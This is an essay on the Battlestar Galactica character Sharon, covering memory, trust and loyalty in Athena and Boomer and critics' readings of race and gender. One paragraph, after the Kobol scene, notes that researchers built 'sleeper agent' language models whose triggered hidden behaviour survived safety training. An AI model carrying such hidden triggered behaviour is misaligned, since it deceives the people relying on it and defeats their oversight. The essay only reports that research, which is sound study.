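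It is also unclear how closely the two women identify with each other. When the Cylons see film of the pregnant Athena in "Final Cut", an Eight says, "I'm still alive. She's still alive!" Kind takes this Eight to be Boomer. But in a scene cut from "Torn", summarized in Battlestar Wiki's *List of Deleted Scenes Season 3 (RDM)*, the other Cylons credit Boomer with creating Hera, and she insists that Sharon did it. By the finale, Boomer would probably find little comfort in Parfit. Athena's memories of her may go no further than the day of the attack, so they include almost nothing of what made Boomer the woman Athena shoots.

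In "The Hub", a season 4 episode that Kind had not seen when she wrote, another Eight tells Helo that she has downloaded Athena's memories. These memories come from Athena's resurrection in "Rapture", so they include her marriage. On a simple memory theory, this Eight has as good a claim to be Helo's wife as the woman he married, which is hard to believe. The memories still affect her, and she seems to expect Helo to be the man she remembers. When he follows Roslin's orders and breaks the humans' agreement with the rebel Cylons, she reproaches him for betraying her trust, and a Cavil then shoots her dead. Helo had earned that trust from Athena over years, but had only just met this Eight.

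So remembering an act can't be what makes someone guilty of it. If the Cylons had given Boomer's memory of shooting Adama to Athena, she would remember pulling the trigger, but she would still have been on Caprica at the time. Forgetting does not remove guilt either. If Boomer had freely planned the shooting and then erased her memory of it, she would still be to blame. Athena is answerable for what she did herself, which includes deceiving Helo. She also blames herself for betraying her own people, which the crew would hardly count as a crime. Halliday (2014), in *Representations of Gender and Subjectivity in 21st Century American Science Fiction Television*, describes a scene in "Occupation" in which Athena tells Adama that her rage in prison was really guilt, partly over that betrayal, and that she had to forgive herself before she could move on.

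### Her word

On Kobol, a man named Meier tries to recruit Athena to help him kill both Adamas. He tells her that Cally murdered Boomer and was barely punished, and he gives her a gun. When the party reaches the tomb, Athena aims at Adama but shoots Meier. She then tells Adama, as Halliday quotes her, that she has no "hidden protocols or programs lying in wait to be activated" and that she makes her own decisions, and she hands him the gun.

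Athena's claim that she has no hidden orders isn't evidence either way, even if she believes it, because Boomer could have said the same thing sincerely a week before she shot Adama. Baltar's test would only confirm that Athena is a Cylon, which she admits. Giving up the gun is better evidence, though an agent on a longer mission might also have spared Adama to get aboard Galactica.

AI researchers use "sleeper agent" for a language model that behaves normally until a trigger in its input sets off hidden behaviour. In January 2024 researchers led by the AI company Anthropic reported that they had built such models deliberately and that standard safety training had not removed the behaviour. In 2025 and 2026 researchers could detect some hidden behaviours, partly by examining models' internal activity, but they had no general way to prove that a model had none.

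Some evidence suggests Athena is right about herself. The Cylons hid Boomer's mission from her so that she could pass as human without lying, but they told Athena about hers, so they had less reason to hide anything from her. In "Final Cut," they are also surprised and overjoyed to learn that she is alive, which would be strange if they had planted her on Galactica. Adama doesn't see that conversation and has to judge her by what she does.

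### The virus and the missing child

In "Flight of the Phoenix", a Cylon computer virus is taking over Galactica. Athena recognizes it and warns Adama that it will kill the crew. With Adama's reluctant permission, she connects herself to the ship's computer, takes in part of the virus and tells Gaeta to wipe the drives. While the computers restart, a huge force of Cylon fighters appears and Galactica cannot defend itself. Athena sends the fighters an altered version of the virus that disables them all, and Galactica's pilots destroy them.

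If Athena had wanted to destroy the ship, she only had to do nothing. Her decision to act is much stronger evidence that she can be trusted than her speech on Kobol, but it still fits Roslin's theory, because Athena and her unborn child were also on board.

The humans give Athena good reasons to regret helping them. An interrogator from another battlestar, Pegasus, beats and sexually assaults her. Adama apologizes and, according to Battlestar Wiki, refers to her as "her" instead of "it" for the first time. Weeks later Roslin, who is dying of cancer, orders the doctors to abort Athena's pregnancy because she fears the child. Marines are already taking Athena to the sickbay when Baltar discovers that the fetus's blood can destroy cancer cells. The blood cures Roslin, at least for a time, and she lets the pregnancy continue.

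After Hera is born, Roslin has the doctor tell the parents that their daughter has died, and secretly gives her to a foster mother. Roslin has good reason to fear that the Cylons will try to take Hera, since they consider her a miracle and want her protected at all costs. But Hera's parents are on a warship, where her mother is already a prisoner, and Roslin could have guarded the child there without making them grieve for her.

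The lie also made the fleet less safe. Athena, who suspects that the humans killed her baby, nearly strangles the doctor. On a later rescue mission to Caprica, she recognizes Cavil as a Cylon but says nothing, so he returns to Galactica with the survivors. When Helo asks her why, she says the humans killed her baby and she no longer cares whether Adama trusts her. Roslin's theory was partly right, since much of Athena's cooperation had depended on her child, but Roslin had taken that child away.

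### Her commission

More than a year later, Athena still believes Hera is dead. She is married to Helo and has become a sort of adviser to Adama, who drinks tea with her in her cell. In "Precipice", he makes her an officer so that she can help rescue the people on New Caprica. She asks how he knows she won't betray him. He says he doesn't, and that this is what trust is.

Adama is right that trust goes beyond proof, but his decision takes less faith than he suggests. He has known her for a long time and has seen her save the ship. He also needs her, because the Centurions guarding New Caprica can't tell her from any other Eight. When she goes in disguise to steal the launch keys for the human ships, the resistance leader Samuel Anders advises her to take off her military dog tags. She refuses, because she has worked too hard for them. Keeping them on is careless for a spy, but it shows how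 much her commission means to her.

While Athena is getting the keys, a Number Three tells her that Hera is alive. Athena replies that Adama would not lie to her. She shoots the Three in both legs, which delays the Three's report to the other Cylons without sending her to a new body, and delivers the keys. Hera is in fact alive, but Adama has not lied, because Roslin had not told him. The episode is strong evidence for Athena's loyalty because Roslin's theory can no longer explain it well. Athena thinks she has no child to protect, and an enemy has just offered her a reason to change sides.

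"A Measure of Salvation" tests her further. The fleet finds some Cylons dying of a disease and plans to execute them near a resurrection ship, so that their downloads will spread the infection and wipe out the Cylons. Athena is immune because she carried Hera. She is horrified, but she tells Helo that she will keep her word to the fleet even if that leaves her the last Cylon alive. Helo sabotages the plan by killing the prisoners before the ship comes within range. Athena shows that she will keep a promise in almost any circumstances, but Helo is surely right that no promise could justify helping with genocide.

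In "The Eye of Jupiter", Boomer comes aboard with a Cylon delegation and tells Athena that Galactica is no longer her home, whatever uniform she wears. According to the captions in the University of Auckland's *The Eye of Jupiter* (2022), Athena replies that she has made her choice and knows where her loyalties lie. Boomer then tells her that Hera is alive, but Athena doesn't believe her. Boomer says the humans would have told such a lie only to a thing, not to a person. This time Adama asks Roslin, who admits that Hera is alive. When Hera's parents confront Adama, he reminds them that their child is still alive and says he hopes they will eventually be grateful for that.

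Athena persuades Helo to shoot her so that she can download among the Cylons and find their daughter, Hera. She pretends to want to stay with them, then escapes with Hera and Caprica Six. The plan is a serious security risk because she takes everything she knows about the fleet to the Cylons, and the Eight in "The Hub" later shows that other Cylons could get at her memories. But her return is also very strong evidence that she is not secretly working for them. On the Cylon ship, she already has her daughter back and is free of the people who lied to her. Hera's illness gives her a reason to seek a human doctor, but she also goes back to her husband and her post.

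### Natalie

In season 4, Athena has a recurring vision of an opera house in which a Six and Baltar take Hera away. She wakes to find that Hera has filled a book with drawings of a blonde woman and the number six. Hera has wandered off, and Athena finds her in a corridor with Natalie, the Six who leads the rebel Cylons and has come to Galactica to discuss their alliance with Adama. Natalie is kneeling to talk to the child. Athena makes sure Hera is safely away, then shoots Natalie, who dies of the wound.

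The rebels' ship jumps away with Roslin, Helo and many of Galactica's pilots on board. Adama confronts Athena in "Sine Qua Non" (captions archived under another episode's title, as the University of Auckland's *Faith*, 2022). He asks whether she hates her own people or was trying to wreck the truce. She tells him about the vision. He replies that she murdered an unarmed woman and broke a promise to him, and adds, "I trusted you." He sends her to the brig and at first refuses to let her keep Hera. Before he leaves Galactica to look for Roslin, he orders Tigh to give the child back because Athena needs her family.

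The philosopher Annette Baier distinguished trust from mere reliance. People who rely on a clock can be let down when it fails, but not betrayed. Adama feels betrayed because he had come to treat Athena as someone who could make and keep a promise. Roslin had mostly tried to predict what Athena would do for her child, and that approach works better for predicting this one act.

The killing shows that Adama can't rely on Athena's judgment when she thinks Hera is in danger, but not that she has a hidden loyalty to the Cylons. The lie about Hera's death makes her fear easier to understand. She also repeats Apollo's mistake by treating one Six as if she were any other. The Six in the vision turns out to be Caprica Six, who helps Baltar carry Hera to safety in the finale.

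### The other Eights

Shortly before she kills Natalie, Athena visits the rebels' ship, where several Eights ask her to lead a mutiny against Natalie. She is disgusted and tells them to stick with the side they have chosen. Her advice is a little hypocritical, since she has changed sides herself and has just joined a mutiny against Starbuck. But she changed sides once and then stayed, while these Eights have barely begun their rebellion against Cavil and already want another.

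An Eight in *The Face of the Enemy*, a series of short web episodes from 2008 and 2009, gives better reason for suspicion. During the occupation of New Caprica, Gaeta was close to her and gave her the names of human prisoners, believing she would get them released, but she used the names to have people killed. Later, when the two are adrift in a small ship with several others, she murders the others to save air for herself and Gaeta. He kills her when he discovers what she did with the names.

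Gaeta trusted this Eight for some of the same reasons that Helo trusted Athena, including affection and shared danger. She seems to have cared for him too, since she killed to keep him alive, but her affection for one human was little evidence of how she would treat the rest. He also had no reliable way to find out what happened to the prisoners he named. By contrast, Adama was in the room when Athena connected herself to Galactica's computer, and he would have known within minutes if she had betrayed him.

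## How critics read the character's race and gender

Apollo is looking at Sharon when he says "You're all the same", an old insult to Asian people. Grace Park, who plays her, is a Canadian born in Los Angeles to Korean parents. Sharon's race has no significance within the story, where nobody in the Colonies remarks on skin colour, but contempt for Cylons is open and constant. Critics have asked whether that contempt stands in for racism, and what difference it makes that Park plays the Cylon the crew see most often.

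### The model minority and the yellow peril

Juliana Hu Pegues, in *Miss Cylon* (2008), compares the two Sharons to two stereotypes of Asian Americans. The "model minority" is hard-working, well educated and quick to fit in. This apparent praise makes acceptance depend on good behaviour, and people have long used it to reproach other minorities. The "yellow peril" is a fear, dating from the nineteenth century, that cunning East Asians will overrun the West. According to published summaries, Pegues matches Boomer to the model minority, because she is a dutiful officer who believes she belongs, and Athena to the yellow peril, because she sets out to deceive.

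The match holds only for the first season. By season 4, Athena is the officer with a husband and a child, and Boomer is the one who comes aboard under false pretences. The two stereotypes were always closely related, though, because Boomer's good record is her cover and she becomes more dangerous as she fits in better.

Andréolle, in *Echoes of the “War on Terror” and Post 9-11 Culture*, connects the difficulty of spotting a Cylon with the trouble American soldiers had telling enemies from civilians in Vietnam, and with the suspicion of Japanese Americans in the Second World War. The United States imprisoned about 120,000 Japanese Americans, and a federal commission later found no documented case of espionage or sabotage among those on the West Coast. The comparison with them is awkward because Boomer does commit sabotage when she blows up the water tanks. A viewer could conclude that the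 suspicion was reasonable, and only Athena's long record of loyalty works against that conclusion.

Pegues seems more interested in how Athena escapes both types. Pegues calls Athena a liminal subject, meaning someone on the threshold between two categories. Athena sides with the humans but won't identify other Cylons hidden among them, which Pegues takes as a refusal of "absolute allegiance". This attractive reading doesn't fit every case. Athena's silence about Cavil came from anger more than principle, and she kept her oath while the fleet planned to exterminate her people, which is about as absolute as allegiance can be.

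A commenter on MediaCommons, a site where scholars discuss short clips, compared Sharon's situation to that of Asian Americans, whom others often treat as new arrivals however many generations their families have lived in the country. Sharon remembers a whole life in the Colonies but still has to prove repeatedly that she belongs there.

### Copies and machines

Eve Bennett's "Techno-butterfly" (2012) deals with Orientalism, the Western habit of picturing Asia as exotic and fundamentally different from the West. In its newer form, techno-Orientalism, Asia stands for the future, and its people seem efficient, mechanical and unemotional. *Technologizing Orientalism* (Roh, Huang and Niu, 2015) traces these images to globalisation. Western nations that compete with Asian ones for wealth and cultural influence use them to express their hopes and fears.

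According to summaries of her article, Bennett sees the old stereotype of conformist, robotic East Asians in Boomer, whose motives as a sleeper agent make no sense in human terms. She sees it again on the basestar, where Boomer meets a crowd of identical Eights. The Eights are naked, although Cylons usually wear clothes, and Bennett links this to the way Western media eroticize East Asian women.

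The Sixes, who are blonde and white, are just as identical and appear in equally large numbers, which partly answers this criticism. But from the second episode, the opening titles set two Eights side by side over the words "There are many copies", so the series did choose Park's face to explain copying. The choice also has an innocent explanation, since two Sharons were already leading separate lives in the plot.

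Viewers have disagreed more about the scene in which Athena cuts her arm and connects herself to Galactica's computer. A scholar writing on MediaCommons in 2007 thought it made her more alien than ever, a piece of equipment plugged in to repair the ship's hard drive. She asked whether it encouraged viewers to see Asians as good with computers but not good at being loyal citizens. One person replied that Athena has to endure pain to join a human group that viewers imagine as white. Another writer found the scene exciting and thought Athena looked powerful, like the hackers in William Gibson's novels who plug their minds into a network.

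The scene supports the first reading better than its defenders allow. Athena proves her loyalty to the humans by wiring her body into a machine, which also gives them new evidence that she is different. But the Hybrids, who pilot the basestars from tanks of fluid, are also wired into machines. They are much closer to being equipment than Athena is, and the actor who plays them is white.

### Butterfly

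In Puccini's opera *Madama Butterfly* (1904), an American naval officer marries Butterfly, a young Japanese woman in Nagasaki, and sails away. She bears his son and waits three years for him. When he returns with an American wife, who is to raise the boy, Butterfly kills herself. The musical *Miss Saigon* (1989) moves the story to Vietnam. Kim, who works in a bar, is separated from her American soldier when the last helicopters leave Saigon, and later shoots herself so that he will take their son to the United States. In *Sanitizing Yellow Peril*, a student essay from the 2020s, Li traces two stock figures through both works, the submissive, self-sacrificing "lotus blossom" and the seductive, dangerous "dragon lady".

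Pegues opens *Miss Cylon* with a description meant to sound familiar: a white soldier is stranded behind enemy lines, and an Asian woman helps him while hiding her job. Critics generally call Helo white, although Tahmoh Penikett, who plays him, has First Nations ancestry through his mother. Athena, like Kim in *Miss Saigon*, loves a man from the other side and has his child. Hera, like the son in *Madame Butterfly*, goes to a woman from her father's people, although neither of Hera's parents agrees to it.

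The most important differences from *Miss Saigon* are in what Helo and Athena do. The musical's soldier leaves on a helicopter, while Helo gives up his seat on the last flight out and never abandons Athena afterwards. Athena later has Helo shoot her so that she can wake among the Cylons and bring her child home. Pegues reads this as a reversal of Kim's suicide in the musical, where Kim dies to send her child away. A commenter in a later MediaCommons discussion made much the same point.

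Bennett also credits Athena with breaking the pattern. Athena is outspoken, argues with Helo and keeps something of her Cylon identity, unlike the obedient wife of the opera. She also stays faithful, so she is not a femme fatale, a woman who seduces a man to ruin him. Bennett adds that the series gets a good deal of suspense from the possibility that Athena won't stay faithful.

Boomer eventually meets the same end as the heroine of the Butterfly story. In the finale she brings a child to a family she can never join, and lets Athena kill her. Pegues wrote before that episode aired. The episode weakens the idea that the series had reversed the Butterfly story, because the Eight who survives is the one who married into the fleet.

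### The mixed child

Pegues argues that the humans' anxiety about Hera reflects white societies' fear of miscegenation, or racial mixing. They exclude Hera's mother from every decision about the child. Roslin's military worries about Hera were reasonable, but she ordered the abortion based on little more than odd blood tests.

LeiLani Nishime, who studies how the media portray multiracial people, compares Athena to Japanese and Korean war brides after 1945. In a note on MediaCommons, she argues that American media used these women to improve the country's image abroad, and that they changed the public's idea of the typical Asian immigrant from a single man to a wife and mother. Athena similarly gains her claim to be a person through her marriage and her child. Nishime's evidence includes a scene in which Athena tells Cally, "You hate me for where I'm from." The producers cut the scene from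 the broadcast, but it is on the DVD. It is probably the closest the series came to letting her speak openly about something like racism.

The finale turns the fear of Hera into reverence. The survivors settle on our Earth in the distant past, and Hera becomes an ancestor of everyone alive today. In *Breeding Unity*, Kustritz (2012) objects that this revives eugenic thinking. Kustritz argues that a story that ends with one genetically ideal child makes it seem reasonable to sacrifice people who are not heterosexual, do not reproduce or do not conform. The fates of the two Sharons fit this criticism uncomfortably well, since Athena, Hera's mother, lives and Boomer, whose only daughter was imaginary, dies.

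The critic Lewis Call, quoted in Midkiff's *Cylons, Dolls, and Hosts* (2018), however, finds hope in the ending because it treats the mixing of humans and Cylons as unfinished work that could still fail. But whether characters dread or revere Hera, they value her chiefly for her blood, and Call's reading doesn't resolve that problem.

### Uniforms

Halliday, whose doctoral thesis has a chapter on race in the series, looks at what the characters wear. She starts from Frantz Fanon, the psychiatrist from Martinique, who wrote in *Black Skin, White Masks* (1952) that white people had put together an identity for him out of stories and fixed it to his body, an identity he called his uniform.

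In the episode "33", Starbuck jokes that Boomer never seems tired because she is a Cylon. In Halliday's view, the pilots find this funny because Boomer wears the same uniform as they do, so they assume she can't be one. Helo trusts Athena on Caprica partly because she is wearing a flight suit. When Athena reaches the fleet, her jailers dress her in the red jumpsuit of the convicts on a prison ship, whose spokesman has called them slaves. Halliday contrasts Boomer, who hides behind her uniform, with Athena, who knows that her memories of wearing one belong to another woman but embraces them anyway. On New Caprica, the humans have mostly stopped wearing uniforms, but Athena arrives in one.

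This reading makes good sense of Athena's refusal to take off her dog tags. Fanon himself would have noticed its limit as an account of race, since he could not change his skin the way people change clothes. Once the crew learn that Boomer is a Cylon, they disregard her years in uniform, and they can recognize Athena as a Cylon by her face whatever she wears.

### Prisoners

Photographs of American guards abusing prisoners at Abu Ghraib, in Iraq, became public in April 2004, and the episode "Pegasus" aired in September 2005. Besides showing the assault on Athena, it reveals that the Pegasus crew have raped and tortured their own Cylon captive, the Six called Gina. Pegues apparently distrusts the impression this gives that Galactica is humane by comparison. She likens Gina's treatment to Abu Ghraib, and Sharon's imprisonment on Galactica to Guantanamo Bay, the American detention camp in Cuba,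 where abuse drew less publicity. The Guantanamo comparison is a good one, since Galactica's crew hold Athena for more than a year without trial.

In "Litmus", investigators question Boomer about the suicide bombing but do not torture her, contrary to some accounts of the character. In the same episode, a Six beats Athena on Caprica to make her staged capture look convincing. The Cylon whom Galactica's crew torture in season 1 is Leoben, when Starbuck has guards hold his head under water during an interrogation. Andréolle reads that scene and Gina's treatment as depictions of the war on terror. Her article also mistakenly names Boomer, rather than Athena, as the Eight who gives birth to Hera. Within the series, Athena spends two seasons trying to correct the same confusion.

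Halliday quotes Eric Greene's very different comparison of Boomer to the United States. Greene wrote that Americans learning about the abuse in Iraq were "like Boomer, becoming something we would never have thought possible". Here she represents the people who did the harm and could not believe it of themselves. In season 3 she helps to run an occupation, and the humans use suicide bombers. So no single real group matches the Eights throughout. According to Andréolle, Moore played down the connection with 11 September and named Vichy France, Vietnam and the West Bank.

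### Women made to order

Some complaints about gender have little to do with race. Dan Hartland, reviewing season 2 for Strange Horizons, asked why Cylon breeding experiments give human men beautiful lovers, while in "The Farm" the Cylons wire human women into machines as incubators. He was also exasperated by how men rush to save Sharon in "Pegasus". He still defended the series because he thought its main concern was that people are individuals and that blanket judgements destroy them.

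Midkiff compares the Cylons with the artificial people of two later series, including *Dollhouse* (2009–10), in which a company wipes people's minds and gives them new personalities to suit its clients. The company gives one of them, Echo, the personality of a baby's mother and alters her body so that she can nurse him. She still tries to reach the child after the company wipes her mind again. In *Battlestar Galactica*, motherhood instead follows the mind into a new body. Athena's pregnancy left antibodies in her blood, but she loses that body when Helo shoots her, and Hera recognizes her in the new one. Midkiff objects that this reduces bodies to containers for minds.

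Others keep judging Sharon by her body, but Boomer and Athena are biologically identical, and Hera still cries with Boomer and settles with Athena. Margaret Rose, whom Midkiff cites, thinks Athena's choices refute the idea that biology fixes character, an idea *Star Trek* never quite escaped with its half-alien and adopted officers. The contrast between Boomer and Athena is also the best answer to Bennett's point about sameness, because the series shows a crowd of identical Asian women but spends four seasons showing how two of them differ.

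Midkiff compares the show's handling of race with that of *Westworld*, a series that began in 2016 and is set in a theme park staffed by artificial people. One of its characters, Bernard, is a machine who appears to be a Black man and has passed as human among his colleagues for years. Midkiff prefers *Westworld*'s casting, and cites Aino-Kaisa Koistinen's objection that *Battlestar Galactica* questions which bodies count as human while giving most of its parts to white actors.

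### Does it matter that nobody planned it?

The producers considered Park for two human characters before they cast her as Boomer, so they can't have designed the role around an Asian woman. If she had played Starbuck and a white actor had played Boomer, the scripts might have been identical, and probably no one would have compared the story to *Miss Saigon*.

That is a good reply to anyone who accuses the producers of setting out to portray Asians as treacherous. It does not answer Pegues or Bennett, whose arguments concern what appears on screen and the ideas audiences already have, because a pattern can exist without anyone intending it. Critics still have to show that the pattern is more than a coincidence, and their readings vary in how well they do this. The Sixes weaken the claim about identical Asians and the Hybrids weaken the claim about machines, but no white character has a story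 as close to *Miss Saigon* as Athena's.

Colour-blind casting also explains only the choice of actor. When Moore planned the second Sharon in his series bible, everyone involved already knew who would play her. The titles, the naked copies and the child all came later. There is no sign that the writers had the opera in mind, but they knew which actor they were writing for.

Park connected the part with her background. In Saria's *Grace 2.0*, she recalls having trouble playing a villain until her future husband told her to think of the Cylons as "an oppressed race". She then drew on family stories about Korea under Japanese rule and felt she had something to fight for. In another interview, which a MediaCommons contributor quotes, she compared Sharon to the children of immigrants, who are "almost like a bridge" between two cultures. She said she was not white in Canada and would not belong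 in Korea either.

Grace Park does not seem to regard the role as demeaning. Asked in 2023 whether her earlier parts would need rewriting today, she said she had been lucky to play flexible characters who did not confine her to a stereotype, according to Cold Tea Collective's *Grace Park reflects on her career and her hopes*. But she thought writers now would celebrate a character's Asian identity. Neither Boomer nor Athena has an Asian identity within the story, since the Colonies have no Asia and the Cylons invented Boomer's family.
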